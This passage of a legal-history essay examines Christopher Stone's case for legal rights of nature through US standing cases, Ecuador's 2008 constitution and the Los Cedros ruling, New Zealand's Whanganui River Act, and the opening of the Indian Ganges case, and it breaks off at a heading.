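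Every other federal suit for a nonhuman that had got past the question of standing by 2010 also had human plaintiffs and relied on the Endangered Species Act, which lets "any person" sue. In a 1999 logging case, the judge based standing on the human plaintiffs and joked that the coho salmon would have to "leap barriers greater than a waterfall" to get into federal court.

*Cetacean Community* differed in having no other plaintiff to rely on, so the Ninth Circuit had to decide whether animals could sue. It held that the Constitution did not stop Congress from letting them sue, but that none of the statutes in the case did so. A court in New England had said much the same in a case about Kama, a dolphin whose transfer from an aquarium to the Navy some animal groups opposed. That court said that if Congress wanted animals to be able to sue, it should say so plainly. Stone had a more practical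 doubt about Kama's case, and asked the dolphin's lawyer how anyone could know whether a dolphin would prefer the aquarium to the Navy.

Stone was less certain than the Ninth Circuit that the Supreme Court would accept such a law. The Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", and judges who interpret those words as the founders understood them might object that the founders never imagined an animal suing. Corporations and ships, Stone's favourite examples in 1972, would not overcome that objection, because the founders knew about lawsuits involving both.

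The Colorado River suit of 2017 could have tested the question for an ecosystem. Members of the environmental group Deep Green Resistance asked a federal court in Denver to recognise the river's ecosystem as a person with rights. They sued as the ecosystem's "next friends", people who act for someone unable to sue, rather than over injuries to themselves. The state's lawyers called the claim frivolous and threatened to seek penalties against the lawyer who filed it. He withdrew the suit that December, before any judge ruled on whether the river could sue.

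### Where human plaintiffs are not enough

Stewart's rule leaves some gaps. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), environmental groups wanted the government to consider endangered species when it paid for projects abroad. The Supreme Court held that their members' hopes of going to see the animals "some day" were too vague to give them standing. Justice Anthony Kennedy admitted that asking for concrete plans might seem like a mere formality, and Stone suggests that a plane ticket and a hotel booking might have been enough.

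Congress passed the Animal Welfare Act to protect warm-blooded animals used in research, but the Secretary of Agriculture left mice, rats and birds out of the regulations. A trial court ruled against him. An appeals court then dismissed the case because none of the people suing had standing. One was a retired researcher who said that if she went back to a laboratory, she would have to spend time persuading the staff to treat the animals humanely. Stone also thought her claim of injury was weak. The mice had a much stronger complaint, and Stone's proposal to let natural things sue in their own names could have changed the result.

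### The litigation and Stone's argument

Stone's 1972 forecast that nature would soon gain rights has not come true in the federal courts. No federal court has held that a river or a valley may sue in its own right, and the Ninth Circuit ruled that whales could not. This is an imperfect test of the predictive reading, because lawyers had an easier way into court and seldom needed to argue that nature itself could sue. But it shows one way an extension of rights can fail that Stone's history leaves out. A milder reform can give supporters of the extension much of what they wanted, and few people then have a reason to keep pushing for the original idea.

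Mineral King also fits the explanatory reading poorly, because Congress valued the valley enough to put it in a national park without giving it any rights. Stone's objection to the whale-watchers' statements fits that reading better. He thought the law teaches people how to think about nature, and teaches them badly when it makes the whales' defenders talk about their own disappointment. Takacs, in *Standing for Rivers, Mountains—and Trees—in the Anthropocene*, argues that standing was Stone's respectable way of raising a larger question about humanity's place in nature. Yet Stone also observed that once the beach-walker has filed her statement, everyone forgets about her and the court concentrates on the whales, which suggests that judges can see what is at stake for a whale even when it has no rights.

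The defensive reading holds up best. The judge in the salmon case joked about it, and Colorado's lawyers called the case against their state frivolous. But the Ninth Circuit dismissed the whales' suit because Congress had not authorized animals to sue, not because a whale could never be a plaintiff. An idea that seemed ridiculous to many lawyers in 1972 was, at least for animals in the Ninth Circuit, something Congress could enact. Congress would still need a reason, and the mice provide a better one than the whales, because people who watch whales can already sue.

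## Ecuador's constitution of 2008

In September 2008, Ecuador's voters approved the first national constitution to give rights to nature. It covers all of nature and lets anyone go to court on behalf of any river in the country, so the question of nature's standing was not left to judges.

### Pachamama and the assembly

Ecuadorians elected an assembly in September 2007 to write the constitution, and President Rafael Correa's party won most of the 130 seats. The members first met in Montecristi that November and approved a draft of 444 articles the following July. Voters passed it by about 64 per cent to 28.

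The articles on nature drew on a much older idea from the Indigenous traditions of the Andes, that Pachamama, or Mother Earth, is a living whole to which people belong. The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Ecuador Constitution of 2008* traces the reform to this worldview and notes that civil society groups made submissions to the assembly. In the preamble, as translated in the Constitute Project's *Ecuador 2008 (rev. 2015)*, the people of Ecuador celebrate Pacha Mama, "of which we are a part and which is vital to our existence".

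CONAIE, the country's largest Indigenous federation, had lobbied for a constitution that would recognise Indigenous peoples, their languages and their land. It also wanted the text to include Pachamama and *sumak kawsay*, a phrase for living well in harmony with nature. But making Ecuador a plurinational state mattered more to the movement than legal rights for rivers. The UBC Wiki's *Vilcabamba River vs. the Provincial Government of Loja*, a student project, describes a plurinational state as the movement's leading demand and says that its goals differed fundamentally from those of environmentalists.

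The assembly also had drafting help from the Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund, a group of American lawyers who had worked on a nature's-rights ordinance for Tamaqua, Pennsylvania, in 2006. If Stone's idea reached Montecristi, it probably came with them, but there is no good evidence that the drafters worked from his article. According to the magazine Distillations, Justice Douglas's dissent in the Mineral King case later became famous in the rights-of-nature movement.

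Stone's students in California were in uproar at the idea of rights for nature. It can hardly have sounded as strange to people who had grown up thinking of the earth as their mother, and who had valued the earth long before any law gave it rights. That counts against at least the strong version of the explanatory reading of Stone's argument, which holds that people cannot see a thing's worth until it has rights. It also shows that whether people find an idea unthinkable can depend on where they live.

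Other Ecuadorians' views in 2008 are harder to judge because they cast a single vote on all 444 articles. A voter who found rights for rivers ridiculous could still have voted yes for the sake of the rest.

### What the four articles provide

Article 10 makes nature a holder of rights, which articles 71 to 74 set out. Under article 71, in the English version published by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, nature has a right to "integral respect for its existence" and to the maintenance and regeneration of its life cycles, structure, functions and evolutionary processes. Any person, community, people or nation can call on the authorities to enforce this right, even if they own no land nearby and have never visited the place.

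Article 72 gives nature a right to restoration that "is independent of the obligation" to compensate the people who depend on it, in the wording quoted in Silene's *Constitution of the Ecuador Republic*. If a mine poisons a river and the villagers downstream can no longer fish, somebody still has to repair the river even after the villagers are paid for their lost catch.

Article 73 requires the state to restrict activities that could drive a species extinct, destroy an ecosystem or permanently alter a natural cycle. Since the article covers risks, a plaintiff can sue before the damage happens. Article 74, which ends the chapter on nature's rights, gives people a right to benefit from the environment and from the natural resources that allow them to live well. The chapter does not rank this right above or below the rights of nature.

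On paper, nature in Ecuador meets all three of Stone's criteria. The first is that the thing can sue at its own behest. Stone wanted a court to appoint a guardian for the forest, and the outcome of the guardian's lawsuits would bind the forest. Ecuador's constitution instead lets anyone sue on nature's behalf, which makes it much easier to get into court. But no one person is responsible for a particular forest, and two people can tell a judge opposite things about what it needs.

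The second criterion is that the court must weigh injury to the thing itself, which can change what a plaintiff has to prove. Craig Kauffman, a political scientist who studies these laws, told the University of Oregon that it can be hard to show that a company has directly damaged an individual, but much easier to show that it has hurt a river or a watershed. Stone's landowners faced the same difficulty because each had only a small loss to prove.

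The third criterion, that relief must benefit the thing, is what article 72 provides, since a court can order repairs as well as damages.

Nature in Ecuador is still partly property. Article 408 of the constitution makes biodiversity the inalienable property of the state, and article 313 lists it among the country's "strategic sectors", alongside oil and minerals. On Kurki's checklist of the incidents of legal personhood, Ecuador's nature has standing and can suffer harms that courts recognise, but it has no general immunity from being owned.

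The four articles also leave judges to decide much, including what counts as a violation and which right prevails in a conflict. Bustos (2026), a law professor at Pace University, writes that unclear rules can leave a government's duties to a particular ecosystem ambiguous. Critics call nature's rights vague, undemocratic and "symbolic window dressing", and Bustos wants legislators, courts and scientific experts to answer these critics with more precise guidance. The charge of vagueness is fair, because almost any road or farm interferes with some natural cycle, and article 71 does not say how much interference is too much.

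### The first lawsuits

The best-known early case concerned the Vilcabamba River in the southern province of Loja. The provincial government had widened a road beside the river and dumped the rock and soil into the water. Two people who owned land on the bank sued on the river's behalf, and in 2011 the provincial court found that the government had violated nature's rights. The plaintiffs were in much the same position as Stone's Jones and might have sued over their own land, but by suing for the river they made its condition the subject of the case. The Australian Earth Laws Alliance, which promotes rights-of-nature laws, counts the case as a success.

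Other plaintiffs lost. In *Can Rights of Nature Make Development More Sustainable?*, Kauffman and Martin (2017) sought to explain why some Ecuadorian lawsuits succeeded and others failed. They observed that scholars had written much about the ethics of nature's rights but little about how to implement them. Kotzé and Villavicencio Calzadilla (2017) titled their article on Ecuador *Somewhere between Rhetoric and Reality*. Luck, in a paper on the obstacles since 2008, wrote that the constitutional articles had increased environmental protection but that enforcing them in court had been "extremely challenging".

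Inside Climate News' *How the Drug War and Energy Transition Are Changing Ecuadorians' Fight* reports that Ecuadorian courts have now handled more than 70 cases involving the rights of nature, far more than the courts of any other country. People evidently use the constitution's rights-of-nature articles, but the total does not show how often nature wins or how many damaging projects went ahead because nobody sued.

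### The Los Cedros ruling

Los Cedros is a cloud forest in north-west Ecuador. The government made 6,400 hectares of it a protected forest in 1994, but in March 2017 the mining ministry granted two concessions there to ENAMI, the state mining company, whose Canadian partner was Cornerstone. The concessions covered 68 per cent of the forest, according to Mongabay's *Mining company pressing to enter Ecuador's Los Cedros Protected Forest* (2020).

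That December the environment ministry's computer system automatically issued a permit for the first stage of exploration after somebody entered the project's details. The regulations classed this stage as low-impact and required no environmental impact study.

The municipality of Cotacachi, where the forest lies, sued in November 2018. A local judge rejected the case eight days later as a purely administrative matter. In 2019 the provincial court reversed that decision and cancelled the permit, but only because nobody had properly consulted nearby communities. Neither court analysed the forest's rights, although the municipality had relied on them.

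The Constitutional Court chose the case for review and decided it by seven votes to two. In *Ruling No. 1149-19-JP/21*, the Constitutional Court of Ecuador (2021) complained that some judges and officials were still not giving nature's rights proper consideration 13 years after the referendum. It held that these rights were legal mandates, not "mere ideals or rhetorical statements".

The government's side argued that exploration had damaged nothing and that the companies had obtained every permit they needed. It also argued that article 407, which bans mining in certain protected areas, allows it everywhere else. The judges thought it illogical for nature to have rights only inside those areas.

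The court then applied the precautionary rule in article 73. It first asked whether mining risked serious and irreversible harm. Researchers had listed 178 species in the forest as at some risk of extinction. Two were critically endangered, while 53 were only "near threatened". The loss of one species can lead to the loss of others that eat it or that it eats, so the court found it plausible that mining would destroy the ecosystem.

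The second question was how much anyone knew about the likely effects. Biologists had described what lived in the forest, but nobody had studied what a metal mine would do to it, and the companies offered no specific evidence that the mine would be safe. The court put the burden of proof on the companies. Because the possible harm was grave and its likelihood unknown, the ministry should have refused the permit.

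An official inspection had found only slight damage: a trail of about 1.5 kilometres, wider in places than the rules allowed, and roughly 100 square metres of cleared vegetation. An American court would have looked for harm to a person, such as a hiker who used the forest. The Ecuadorian judges based their decision about nature's rights on the danger to the forest and its species, and dealt separately with the neighbouring communities' rights to water and to consultation.

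The court banned mining and every other extractive activity in Los Cedros. It confirmed the cancellation of the exploration and water permits. It also ordered the companies to remove anything they had built and replant what they had cleared, at their own expense. The environment ministry had six months to start work with local people on a plan for the forest and a year to revise its rules on permits. The Ombudsman's Office, a public body that defends constitutional rights, had to inspect the forest every three months.

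Four of the seven judges in the majority cast concurring votes, agreeing with the result but not with all of the reasoning. Enrique Herrería thought the test of scientific uncertainty was too loose. Scientists are never certain about all the effects of anything, he pointed out, so a court that took the test literally could block activities the country needs. He would have relied on the high probability of irreparable harm. His objection has some force, because under the majority's approach the outcome can depend on how little anyone knows about a place, and a rich, little-studied forest is almost impossible to mine lawfully. The majority might have accepted that result because extinction is irreversible.

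Karla Andrade and Daniela Salazar asked why the court had to name this forest as a holder of rights when the constitution already protected all of nature. They thought the majority had not explained what the forest gained from being named.

Nature's rights probably changed the result, even though the provincial court had already cancelled the permit over the failure to consult. Under article 398, a higher authority can approve a project even if most of a community objects, so the companies could have held proper meetings and applied again. They might even have found support, because an ENAMI official had reported that leaders of one village, El Paraíso, favoured the mine. The ban on all mining in Los Cedros rested largely on the rights of nature.

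### What happened in the forest

OpenGlobalRights' *Are Rights of Nature Working?* reports that mining operations stopped the month after the ruling. It summarises the MOTH Project's *The Impact of the Rights of Nature* (2024), a study by New York University researchers who visited the forest in October 2022 and May 2024 and interviewed people involved in enforcing the ruling. YES! Magazine (2024) reports that the companies' equipment and staff had gone. The researchers support rights for nature and have an interest in finding that they work, but the absence of a mining camp is easy to check.

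The ministry did much less well with the tasks that needed continuing effort. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), it published a management plan without involving local communities and was slow to carry it out. Officials monitored the forest from February 2022 until September 2023 and held some training, but did little afterwards. The ministry also had not taken significant steps to update its wider rules, so although the order to stop mining worked, the orders meant to prevent similar cases elsewhere were mostly ineffective.

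Later plaintiffs have still used the ruling's approach successfully. In March 2023 the provincial court in Imbabura considered another ENAMI project, in the nearby Intag Valley, where rare frogs live. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, the company's impact study had failed to list the species properly or to explain how the project would avoid endangering them further. The court revoked the licence and stopped the mining until ENAMI consulted the public again and produced a better study. This was a narrower victory than the one at Los Cedros, because the company can return if it meets those conditions. According to IFLScience's *Mother Nature Has Legal Rights In Ecuador*, another judge recognised the Alambí River as a holder of rights in October 2023 and annulled a water permit for a hydroelectric project.

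### Oil, mining and the vote of 2025

None of this has ended Ecuador's dependence on extraction. In *El duro precio del extractivismo en Ecuador*, Ceballos (2026) argues that the promises of 2008 are endangered by an economy that is still built on oil and minerals and is now expanding into new territories. In 2025 President Daniel Noboa's government merged the environment ministry with the ministry for energy and mines, so the officials who are supposed to defend Los Cedros now belong to the same ministry as those who promote mining.

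In February 2026 the National Assembly passed most of a new mining and energy law with 77 votes, after Noboa submitted the bill as economically urgent. The government says the law will attract legitimate investment and help fight illegal mining. Yasunidos, which campaigns against oil drilling in the Yasuní national park, called the law a retreat from the constitution's protection of nature and announced a challenge in the Constitutional Court, as reported in Expreso's *Yasunidos presentará acción de inconstitucionalidad tras aprobarse ley minera* (2026).

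Defenders of nature's rights reply that the results should be compared with what would have happened without those rights. OpenGlobalRights argues that Los Cedros would probably have suffered environmental damage and lost species, as other mined forests have. That is reasonable for Los Cedros, though exploration does not always lead to a mine. The articles also do not ban all mining. Stone did not want nature's rights to be absolute, and article 74 lets people benefit from natural resources. The continued expansion of mining is better evidence against the larger claim that constitutional rights will by themselves change how a government values nature.

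These rights also depend on people willing to sue. Article 71 lets anyone speak for a forest, but that is of little use if people are afraid to. In Front Line Defenders' *Informe de la Misión Internacional de Observación y Solidaridad* (2026), an international mission of human rights groups reported on attacks on civil society in Ecuador and the criminalisation of its work, and linked them to militarisation and extraction.

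Noboa had already tried to replace the whole constitution. On 16 November 2025 he asked voters to approve an elected assembly to write a new one, along with three other proposals, including an end to the ban on foreign military bases. Voters rejected all four, according to International IDEA's *Ecuador* (2025). CuencaHighLife's *Voters hand Noboa a stunning referendum defeat* (2025) reported 61.5 per cent against the assembly with 95 per cent of the votes counted. Articles 71 to 74 therefore remain in force.

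The campaign shows the opponents' case more clearly than the 2008 vote does. In *The People's Verdict*, Martínez-Moscoso (2025) recalls that the government and its supporters criticised the recognition of nature's rights in particular. They complained that no other constitution contained anything like it, and that strong environmental protection held back the economy. The defensive reading of Stone's argument answers the first complaint, since being unusual is little evidence that a law is bad. The second is an economic claim, and Stone's history has no bearing on whether it is true.

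As in 2008, the ballot did not ask about nature's rights separately, so it would be a mistake to treat the result as a vote for Pachamama. Martínez-Moscoso thinks many people feared losing their existing rights, including environmental ones, but he also mentions police violence against Indigenous protesters, a suggestion that a foreign base might go on the Galápagos Islands, and Noboa's refusal to give details of the new constitution before the vote.

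The articles are not entirely safe. Noboa's party has a majority in the legislature, which could change the law that governs the Constitutional Court. Soon after the defeat, Noboa appointed Enrique Herrería as his new chief legal counsel. Herrería is the former judge who had worried that the Los Cedros ruling could stop activities the state needs.

The courts also face opponents more sympathetic than a mining company. Biologists thought the Jambato harlequin toad had died out in Ecuador until 2016, when a child found a surviving population near the Andean town of Angamarca. In *What does it mean to give nature rights?* (2026), Brookshire describes a legal case over a local road upgrade that began without proper environmental safeguards. The townspeople were delighted to have the toad at first, but they need the road.

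## New Zealand's Whanganui River

In March 2017, New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui, the country's third-longest river, a legal person and created an office of two people to speak for it. This was narrower than Ecuador's constitution, which gives rights to all of nature and lets anyone enforce them. The New Zealand law settled a long dispute between the government and the Māori people of the Whanganui, and many of its details are compromises between the two sides.

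### A dispute from the 1870s

The British Crown and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, one of New Zealand's founding documents, in 1840. The Whanganui iwi (tribes) have maintained ever since that they never knowingly gave up their rights in the river. In the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, the Crown, meaning the New Zealand government, admits much of what it did there. From the mid-1880s it removed eel and lamprey weirs, an important source of food, so that steamboats could pass. Some people who tried to protect the weirs were convicted. A 1903 statute declared that the beds of navigable rivers had "always been vested in the Crown". Decades later, the government diverted the river's headwaters for the Tongariro hydroelectric scheme without consulting the iwi.

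Chris Finlayson, the minister responsible for the settlement, dated the fight for the river to the 1870s, according to the NZ Herald. Whanganui Māori petitioned Parliament, and between 1938 and 1962 they pursued one of the longest cases in the country's history through several courts and a royal commission. Some rulings found that they had held the riverbed in 1840 under their own customs, yet the Crown kept it. Under English law, they had to claim the bed as a piece of land, although they had always regarded the bed, banks, water and fish as parts of "a single living being", as their spokesman Gerrard Albert told the Whanganui Chronicle.

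### Why personhood suited both sides

In August 2012 the government signed a preliminary agreement that recognised the river's "independent voice", as *The River as a legal person* recounts. The full settlement followed in 2014, and Parliament made it law in 2017.

The Act gave the Crown's parts of the riverbed to the river. Returning them to the iwi was the obvious remedy for having taken them, but it would have given the iwi title to only one part of something they had always said was indivisible, and the government would have had to hand a public waterway to one group of citizens. In effect, as the Whanganui Chronicle put it, the river owns itself, so neither the iwi nor the Crown had to accept the other as the river's owner.

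Ownership of the water was harder still to settle, because farms, towns and power stations use it. The Act does not resolve the question. Under section 16, it neither creates nor removes any rights to water, and under section 46, the river's ownership of its bed gives it no property rights in the water flowing over it.

This account of the two sides' motives is partly inferred from the terms they agreed. The evidence is more direct for Te Urewera, a forested region that became a legal person in 2014 in a settlement with another iwi, Tūhoe. According to The Spinoff's *If the hills could sue* (2017), Tūhoe had long held out for ownership of the national park there. When the government grew wary of returning it, legal personality emerged as an alternative almost overnight.

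The Whanganui settlement also included $80 million in financial redress, $30 million for a fund to improve the river's health, and $1 million to set up the new legal arrangements.

### What the Act provides

The river's name in the Act is Te Awa Tupua. Section 12 recognises it as "an indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea, with "all its physical and metaphysical elements". Section 13 lists four intrinsic values. The first is that the river is a source of spiritual and physical sustenance, and the second is that it is a single whole. The third is that the iwi and hapū (sub-tribes) of the river have an inalienable connection with it and a responsibility for its well-being, which the Act expresses in the saying "I am the River and the River is me". The fourth is that the river's many streams and communities form one entity and work together for its health.

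The law is best known for section 14, which declares that Te Awa Tupua "has all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". An office called Te Pou Tupua exercises them in the river's name. Under section 20, the office has two members, one nominated by the iwi with interests in the river and the other by a government minister. The members must act in the river's interests and in line with the four values, and they are not personally liable for what they do in good faith.

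Te Pou Tupua, advised by a three-person group, also runs the fund to support the river's health and well-being. A separate committee of up to 17 people draws up a strategy for the river. Its members come from iwi, councils, conservation, tourism, farming and Genesis Energy, an electricity company, so they include some of the river's largest users.

Section 15 of the Act requires officials who make decisions affecting the river under certain other laws to "recognise and provide for" its status and values. Under a second group of laws, they need only "have particular regard to" them. In both cases they must still follow the purpose of the law they are applying, and they keep their discretion, including over whether to treat the river's status as decisive. When they issue a written decision, they must state how they complied. This resembles the procedural duties that Stone wanted to impose on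 private companies as well as public agencies.

The river's rights have extensive limits. Section 16 preserves existing private property rights in the river, and section 46 preserves existing permits, public access and the rights of state-owned companies. People do not need Te Pou Tupua's consent to take, dam or divert the water, or to discharge waste into it, though they may need it for a project that uses the bed. The river received only the parts of the bed that the Crown owned, and it can't sell them. Other owners keep theirs unless they agree to transfer them.

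These provisions protect the Tongariro power scheme. The Crown acknowledges in section 69 that diverting the headwaters "remains a significant grievance" for the iwi, but the Act does not require anyone to send the water back.

### The river under Stone's three criteria

Stone's first criterion is that a thing can sue at its own behest. The Whanganui meets it more clearly than the palila or the Byram River did, because it needs no human co-plaintiff. Collins and Esterling note in *Fluid Personality* that the river can sue those who harm it. But only its two representatives, together called Te Pou Tupua, can bring the case. A stranger who thinks the river is in danger has to persuade them to act, whereas in Ecuador a stranger can go to court for a river directly. The government nominates one of the two representatives, which could be a problem if the government were the polluter.

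It is less certain that the Act meets the second criterion, which requires a court to weigh injury to the river. The Act does not give the river a right to a minimum flow or to clean water, or explain how a judge should value damage to it. As the owner of part of its bed, the river could presumably sue over harm to that land, as Jones could over his. Such a suit would fit Stone's argument poorly, because he wanted a stream's own injury to count regardless of whose property was damaged. The duty on officials is clearer, and a court reviewing a permit can check whether they fulfilled it.

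Section 63 does correct a fault Stone found in the common law, which let Jones sell his injunction back to the factory. Even if Te Pou Tupua consents to a project in writing, the authority deciding on the permit must still consider the project's effects on the river, so the river's representatives can't bargain those effects away.

The third criterion is that relief must benefit the thing itself. Any damages the river won would belong to it, as a company's belong to the company, and the fund can accept money from any source. This is close to the trust fund Stone proposed in 1972. The $30 million, however, came from the government to settle people's claims, not from a polluter as compensation.

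By 2010 Stone had concluded that rivers have no preferences and that the law must choose which state of a river to protect. Section 13 partly settles that choice by giving the river's representatives a set of values to work from. These values won't settle every case, because the Act defines health and well-being to include economic and social well-being as well as environmental. Someone could argue in good faith that a dam serves the river's well-being.

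### How much came from Stone

The best-documented link between Stone and New Zealand is at the University of Otago, where Jacinta Ruru, a Māori law professor, cites his argument that the environment needed legal standing. She supervised James Morris's master's thesis, *Affording New Zealand rivers legal personality* (2009), in which he asked whether personhood could serve Māori aspirations to share in managing rivers. Morris and Ruru developed the idea in *Giving voice to rivers* (2010), an article in the *Australian Indigenous Law Review*. They start from the Māori view of many rivers as ancestors and ask whether legal personality could be a "vehicle" for recognising Indigenous peoples' relationships to water. Stone wanted streams to have rights so that they would count for their own sake, while Morris and Ruru considered personhood partly because of the relationship between rivers and the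 people who belonged to them.

The article came out two years before the preliminary agreement, so it could have influenced the negotiators. But while Morris was working on the thesis, he and Ruru knew that Whanganui iwi were already pressing for the river's rights in their own settlement talks. A Spinoff article sponsored by the University of Otago calls the new laws a recognition of Ruru's research but names no negotiator who used it. In section 71 of the Act, however, the Crown acknowledges that the recognition of the river is based on the customary law and knowledge of Whanganui Iwi.

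The International Water Law Project traces the idea of a natural object with legal personhood and a guardian to Stone's 1972 article, and calls New Zealand the first country to enact it for a river. That is a fair history of the idea in Western legal writing, but it does not show that the people who negotiated the settlement got it from him. At most, the evidence supports the claim that Stone helped some lawyers describe, in terms their profession already understood, a relationship that the iwi had been asserting for generations.

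### An old relationship or a new holder of rights

The river may not belong in Stone's history if the Act only recognised what Whanganui Māori had always believed. Stone lists outsiders who gained legal rights one by one, but Whanganui Māori never thought of the river as an outsider. Ruru told The Spinoff that "our lands around us have always had personality", and said the new laws used a Western legal concept to embrace that view.

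The idea of the river as a living whole was unfamiliar to English law, but not to the people who lived beside it. This counts against the explanatory reading of Stone's argument, because the iwi valued the river for itself long before it had rights. The case also weakens the predictive reading. If the river became a legal person because a people with a Treaty claim had demanded recognition of their bond with it for some 140 years, its success is weak evidence about the prospects of something with no such history, such as an AI system.

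The Whanganui case better supports the defensive reading of Stone's argument, as a warning against judging proposals by their strangeness. For much of the twentieth century, lawyers could discuss who owned the riverbed but had no way to consider the river as a whole. They treated a convention of English property law as though it were the only way to think about a river. There is less evidence that people laughed at the idea once it was proposed. The parliamentary commentary on New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill* called the bill "unusual", a weaker word than "unthinkable". However, according to the Allard School of Law, Ruru, one of its advocates, never imagined that New Zealand would adopt such concepts so quickly.

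Still, Parliament went beyond "recognition". The river can now own land, hold money and sue, none of which it could do before 2017. Māori had also never understood the river as a legal person, a category that Western lawyers developed for bodies such as companies. Writing from a Māori perspective, Simon (2026) argues in *The limits of legal personhood* that the Act translates Māori ideas into a form acceptable in Western law and leaves the Crown with the final say over land and water. The river, he writes, becomes a legal subject "only through human proxies", and the state helps to choose them. For Simon, real change would mean returning authority to Māori.

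The text of the Act supports much of Simon's criticism, especially the sections on water and existing permits. His objection to human proxies is weaker, because a river needs somebody to speak for it in any legal system, including a Māori one. The important questions are who chooses the speaker and what the speaker can stop. Simon's argument also limits the claim that the Act restored an older order. If it had, the iwi would have regained the authority they exercised over the river before 1840, rather than a share in appointing its representatives.

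The settlement covered only the river, so Whanganui Māori's other claims remained. In September 2026 Parliament passed a separate settlement for Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui, a group whose grievances included war and the Crown's purchase of 89,000 acres in 1848. The new settlement provides $30 million in financial and commercial redress and returns 27 culturally significant sites, according to Te Ao Māori News' *‘Generations of hurt’* (2026).

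### What has changed since 2017

An Indian court soon relied on the law in a ruling on the Ganges. Raffaele Sindoni, a doctoral researcher at Yale, conducted the most recent study of how the New Zealand law works in practice. He spent five months in Whanganui and interviewed about 40 people, including hapū leaders, farmers, councillors, foresters, lawyers and members of bodies that speak for the river.

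Te Ao Māori News' *Yale researcher studies impact of Whanganui River's legal personhood* (2026) reports his finding that the Act's most significant effects so far have come through "a slow cultural shift". Local officials are reconsidering what they owe the river, and some Pākehā farmers (New Zealanders of European descent) are rethinking their relationship with land and water, a few of them reluctantly. This supports the explanatory reading better than anything in Stone's article, because these people did not grow up thinking of the river as an ancestor and seem to have begun to see it differently after the law changed. But the findings are preliminary, and interviews can't separate the effect of personhood from that of the apology, the money and years of negotiation. Any change in the water may also come long after attitudes change.

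*Reimagining riverine rights* compares the Whanganui with the Turag River in Bangladesh and the Yarra in Australia. It finds that legal status can help address past wrongs, but its impact depends on whether the institutions around a river can put the law into practice.

The Waikato, another large river in the North Island, has substantial legal protection without being a legal person. Its 2010 settlement produced a restoration strategy that regional planners must put into effect. In June 2026 the Environment Court largely upheld a plan based on this strategy, after nearly a decade of hearings and appeals by farmers and industry. The plan requires landowners to reduce the contaminants that reach the water, and the judges said that restoration would take "a large momentum shift" away from current practice, according to Te Ao Māori News' *River iwi celebrate landmark victory after more than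 a decade* (2026). The local MP, Hana-Rāwhiti Maipi-Clarke, says that the Waikato strategy can override other legislation. The duties in the Whanganui Act, by contrast, have to fit the purposes of the laws that officials are already applying. The Waikato strategy may be more useful for keeping farm runoff out of a river.

But by August the government had imposed a six-year pause on the plan, as Te Ao Māori News' *Hana-Rāwhiti Maipi-Clarke calls on govt to honour Waikato and Waipā awa commitments* (2026) reports. Winston Peters, leader of the coalition party New Zealand First, called the plan "economic vandalism" and said it could affect more than 4,500 farms. Since the government could put off a court-approved plan for one river, it could also delay measures for another, even if that river is a legal person.

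### Te Urewera, Taranaki Maunga and the politics of 2026

New Zealand has now granted legal personality to three places. Te Urewera was the first, in 2014, with the same rights and liabilities that the river received in 2017. Finlayson said after the river's recognition that the idea should not spread around the country, but it has since been applied to the mountain Taranaki Maunga, which the colonial government confiscated in 1865. *Koskoca dağı insan yerine koydular*, in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports that the law took effect on 1 April 2025 and transferred the national park's land to the mountain's new legal personality. Iwi and the government each appoint four of the eight members of the board that acts for it. Businesses seeking to operate in the park must explain how their plans fit the mountain's status and values, and visitors keep their access.

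All three grants came from settlements between the Crown and particular iwi, so they are not three separate decisions that nature deserves rights. They give little reason to expect personhood for a river or mountain that no iwi has claimed.

The politics around those settlements became more hostile before the election of November 2026. New Zealand First promised to abolish the Waitangi Tribunal, which has heard Māori claims of Treaty breaches since 1975, and replace it with a commission that would finish the older claims. Its libertarian coalition partner, ACT, also wanted to close the Tribunal, according to The Straits Times' *New Zealand Nationalist Party vows to scrap longtime indigenous tribunal*. Whanganui Māori had taken their river claims to the Tribunal before they settled. Closing it would not change the river's status but could make further grants of such status less likely.

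ACT's other proposal is more relevant to the river. In October its spokesman Simon Court promised a rule to stop officials from counting a purely spiritual belief, on its own, as an adverse effect when deciding on a permit. He objected, for example, to conditions that make housing developers pay for a Māori blessing before construction. The rule might seem to conflict with the Whanganui Act, which calls the river "a spiritual and physical entity", but Court said that rights in Treaty settlement legislation would keep their protection, according to Te Ao Māori News' *ACT pledges to ban compulsory karakia from resource consents if elected* (2026).

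The exemption suggests that the settlement gives the river political protection that personhood alone might not. In July, the government decided to end a set of agreements between iwi and councils. Anaru Marshall, a leader of the iwi Ngāti Maru, was confident that a separate agreement over the Waitara River would survive because it rested on settlement law, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Disappointment and shock as Govt strikes out iwi-council deals* (2026). The pause on the Waikato plan, however, is a reason to be less confident.

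None of this protection is constitutional. Carwyn Jones, an expert on Treaty law, notes in Te Ao Māori News' *ACT’s ‘one law for all’ policy an attempt to re-litigate Treaty Principles* (2026) that New Zealand's Parliament has no real limits on the laws it can pass. It could repeal the river's personhood with an ordinary statute. Ecuador's president, by contrast, needed a referendum to replace the constitution that protects nature there, and lost the vote.

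## Court rulings on the Ganges in India and the Atrato in Colombia

Judges in Colombia and India gave rivers legal rights without a statute requiring it, whereas Ecuador's voters gave rights to nature and New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person. Colombia's Constitutional Court recognised the Atrato River as a holder of rights in November 2016. Four months later, the High Court of Uttarakhand, a Himalayan state in northern India, declared the Ganges and its tributary the Yamuna legal persons. India's Supreme Court suspended that ruling after 109 days, but the Colombian ruling still stands.

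### A dispute over buildings by the Ganges

The Indian case began in 2014, when Mohammed Salim sued over illegal building and encroachment along the Ganges, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor. In December 2016 the High Court told officials to evict two occupants from government land, banned mining in the riverbed, and ordered the central government to set up a Ganga Management Board, which Parliament had provided for in 2000.

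By March 2017 the occupants were still there and the board did not exist. A senior official told the judges that neither Uttarakhand nor neighbouring Uttar Pradesh was cooperating. In *Mohd. Salim Vs. State of Uttarakhand and Ors* (2017), the High Court of Uttarakhand called this "a sign of non-governance" and gave the district magistrate seven days to evict the occupants or face suspension. The judges then wrote that the Ganges and Yamuna were losing "their very existence" and that this required extraordinary measures. Among those measures, they made the rivers legal persons, seemingly in part because the state governments had ignored more ordinary orders.

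### Gods that own land

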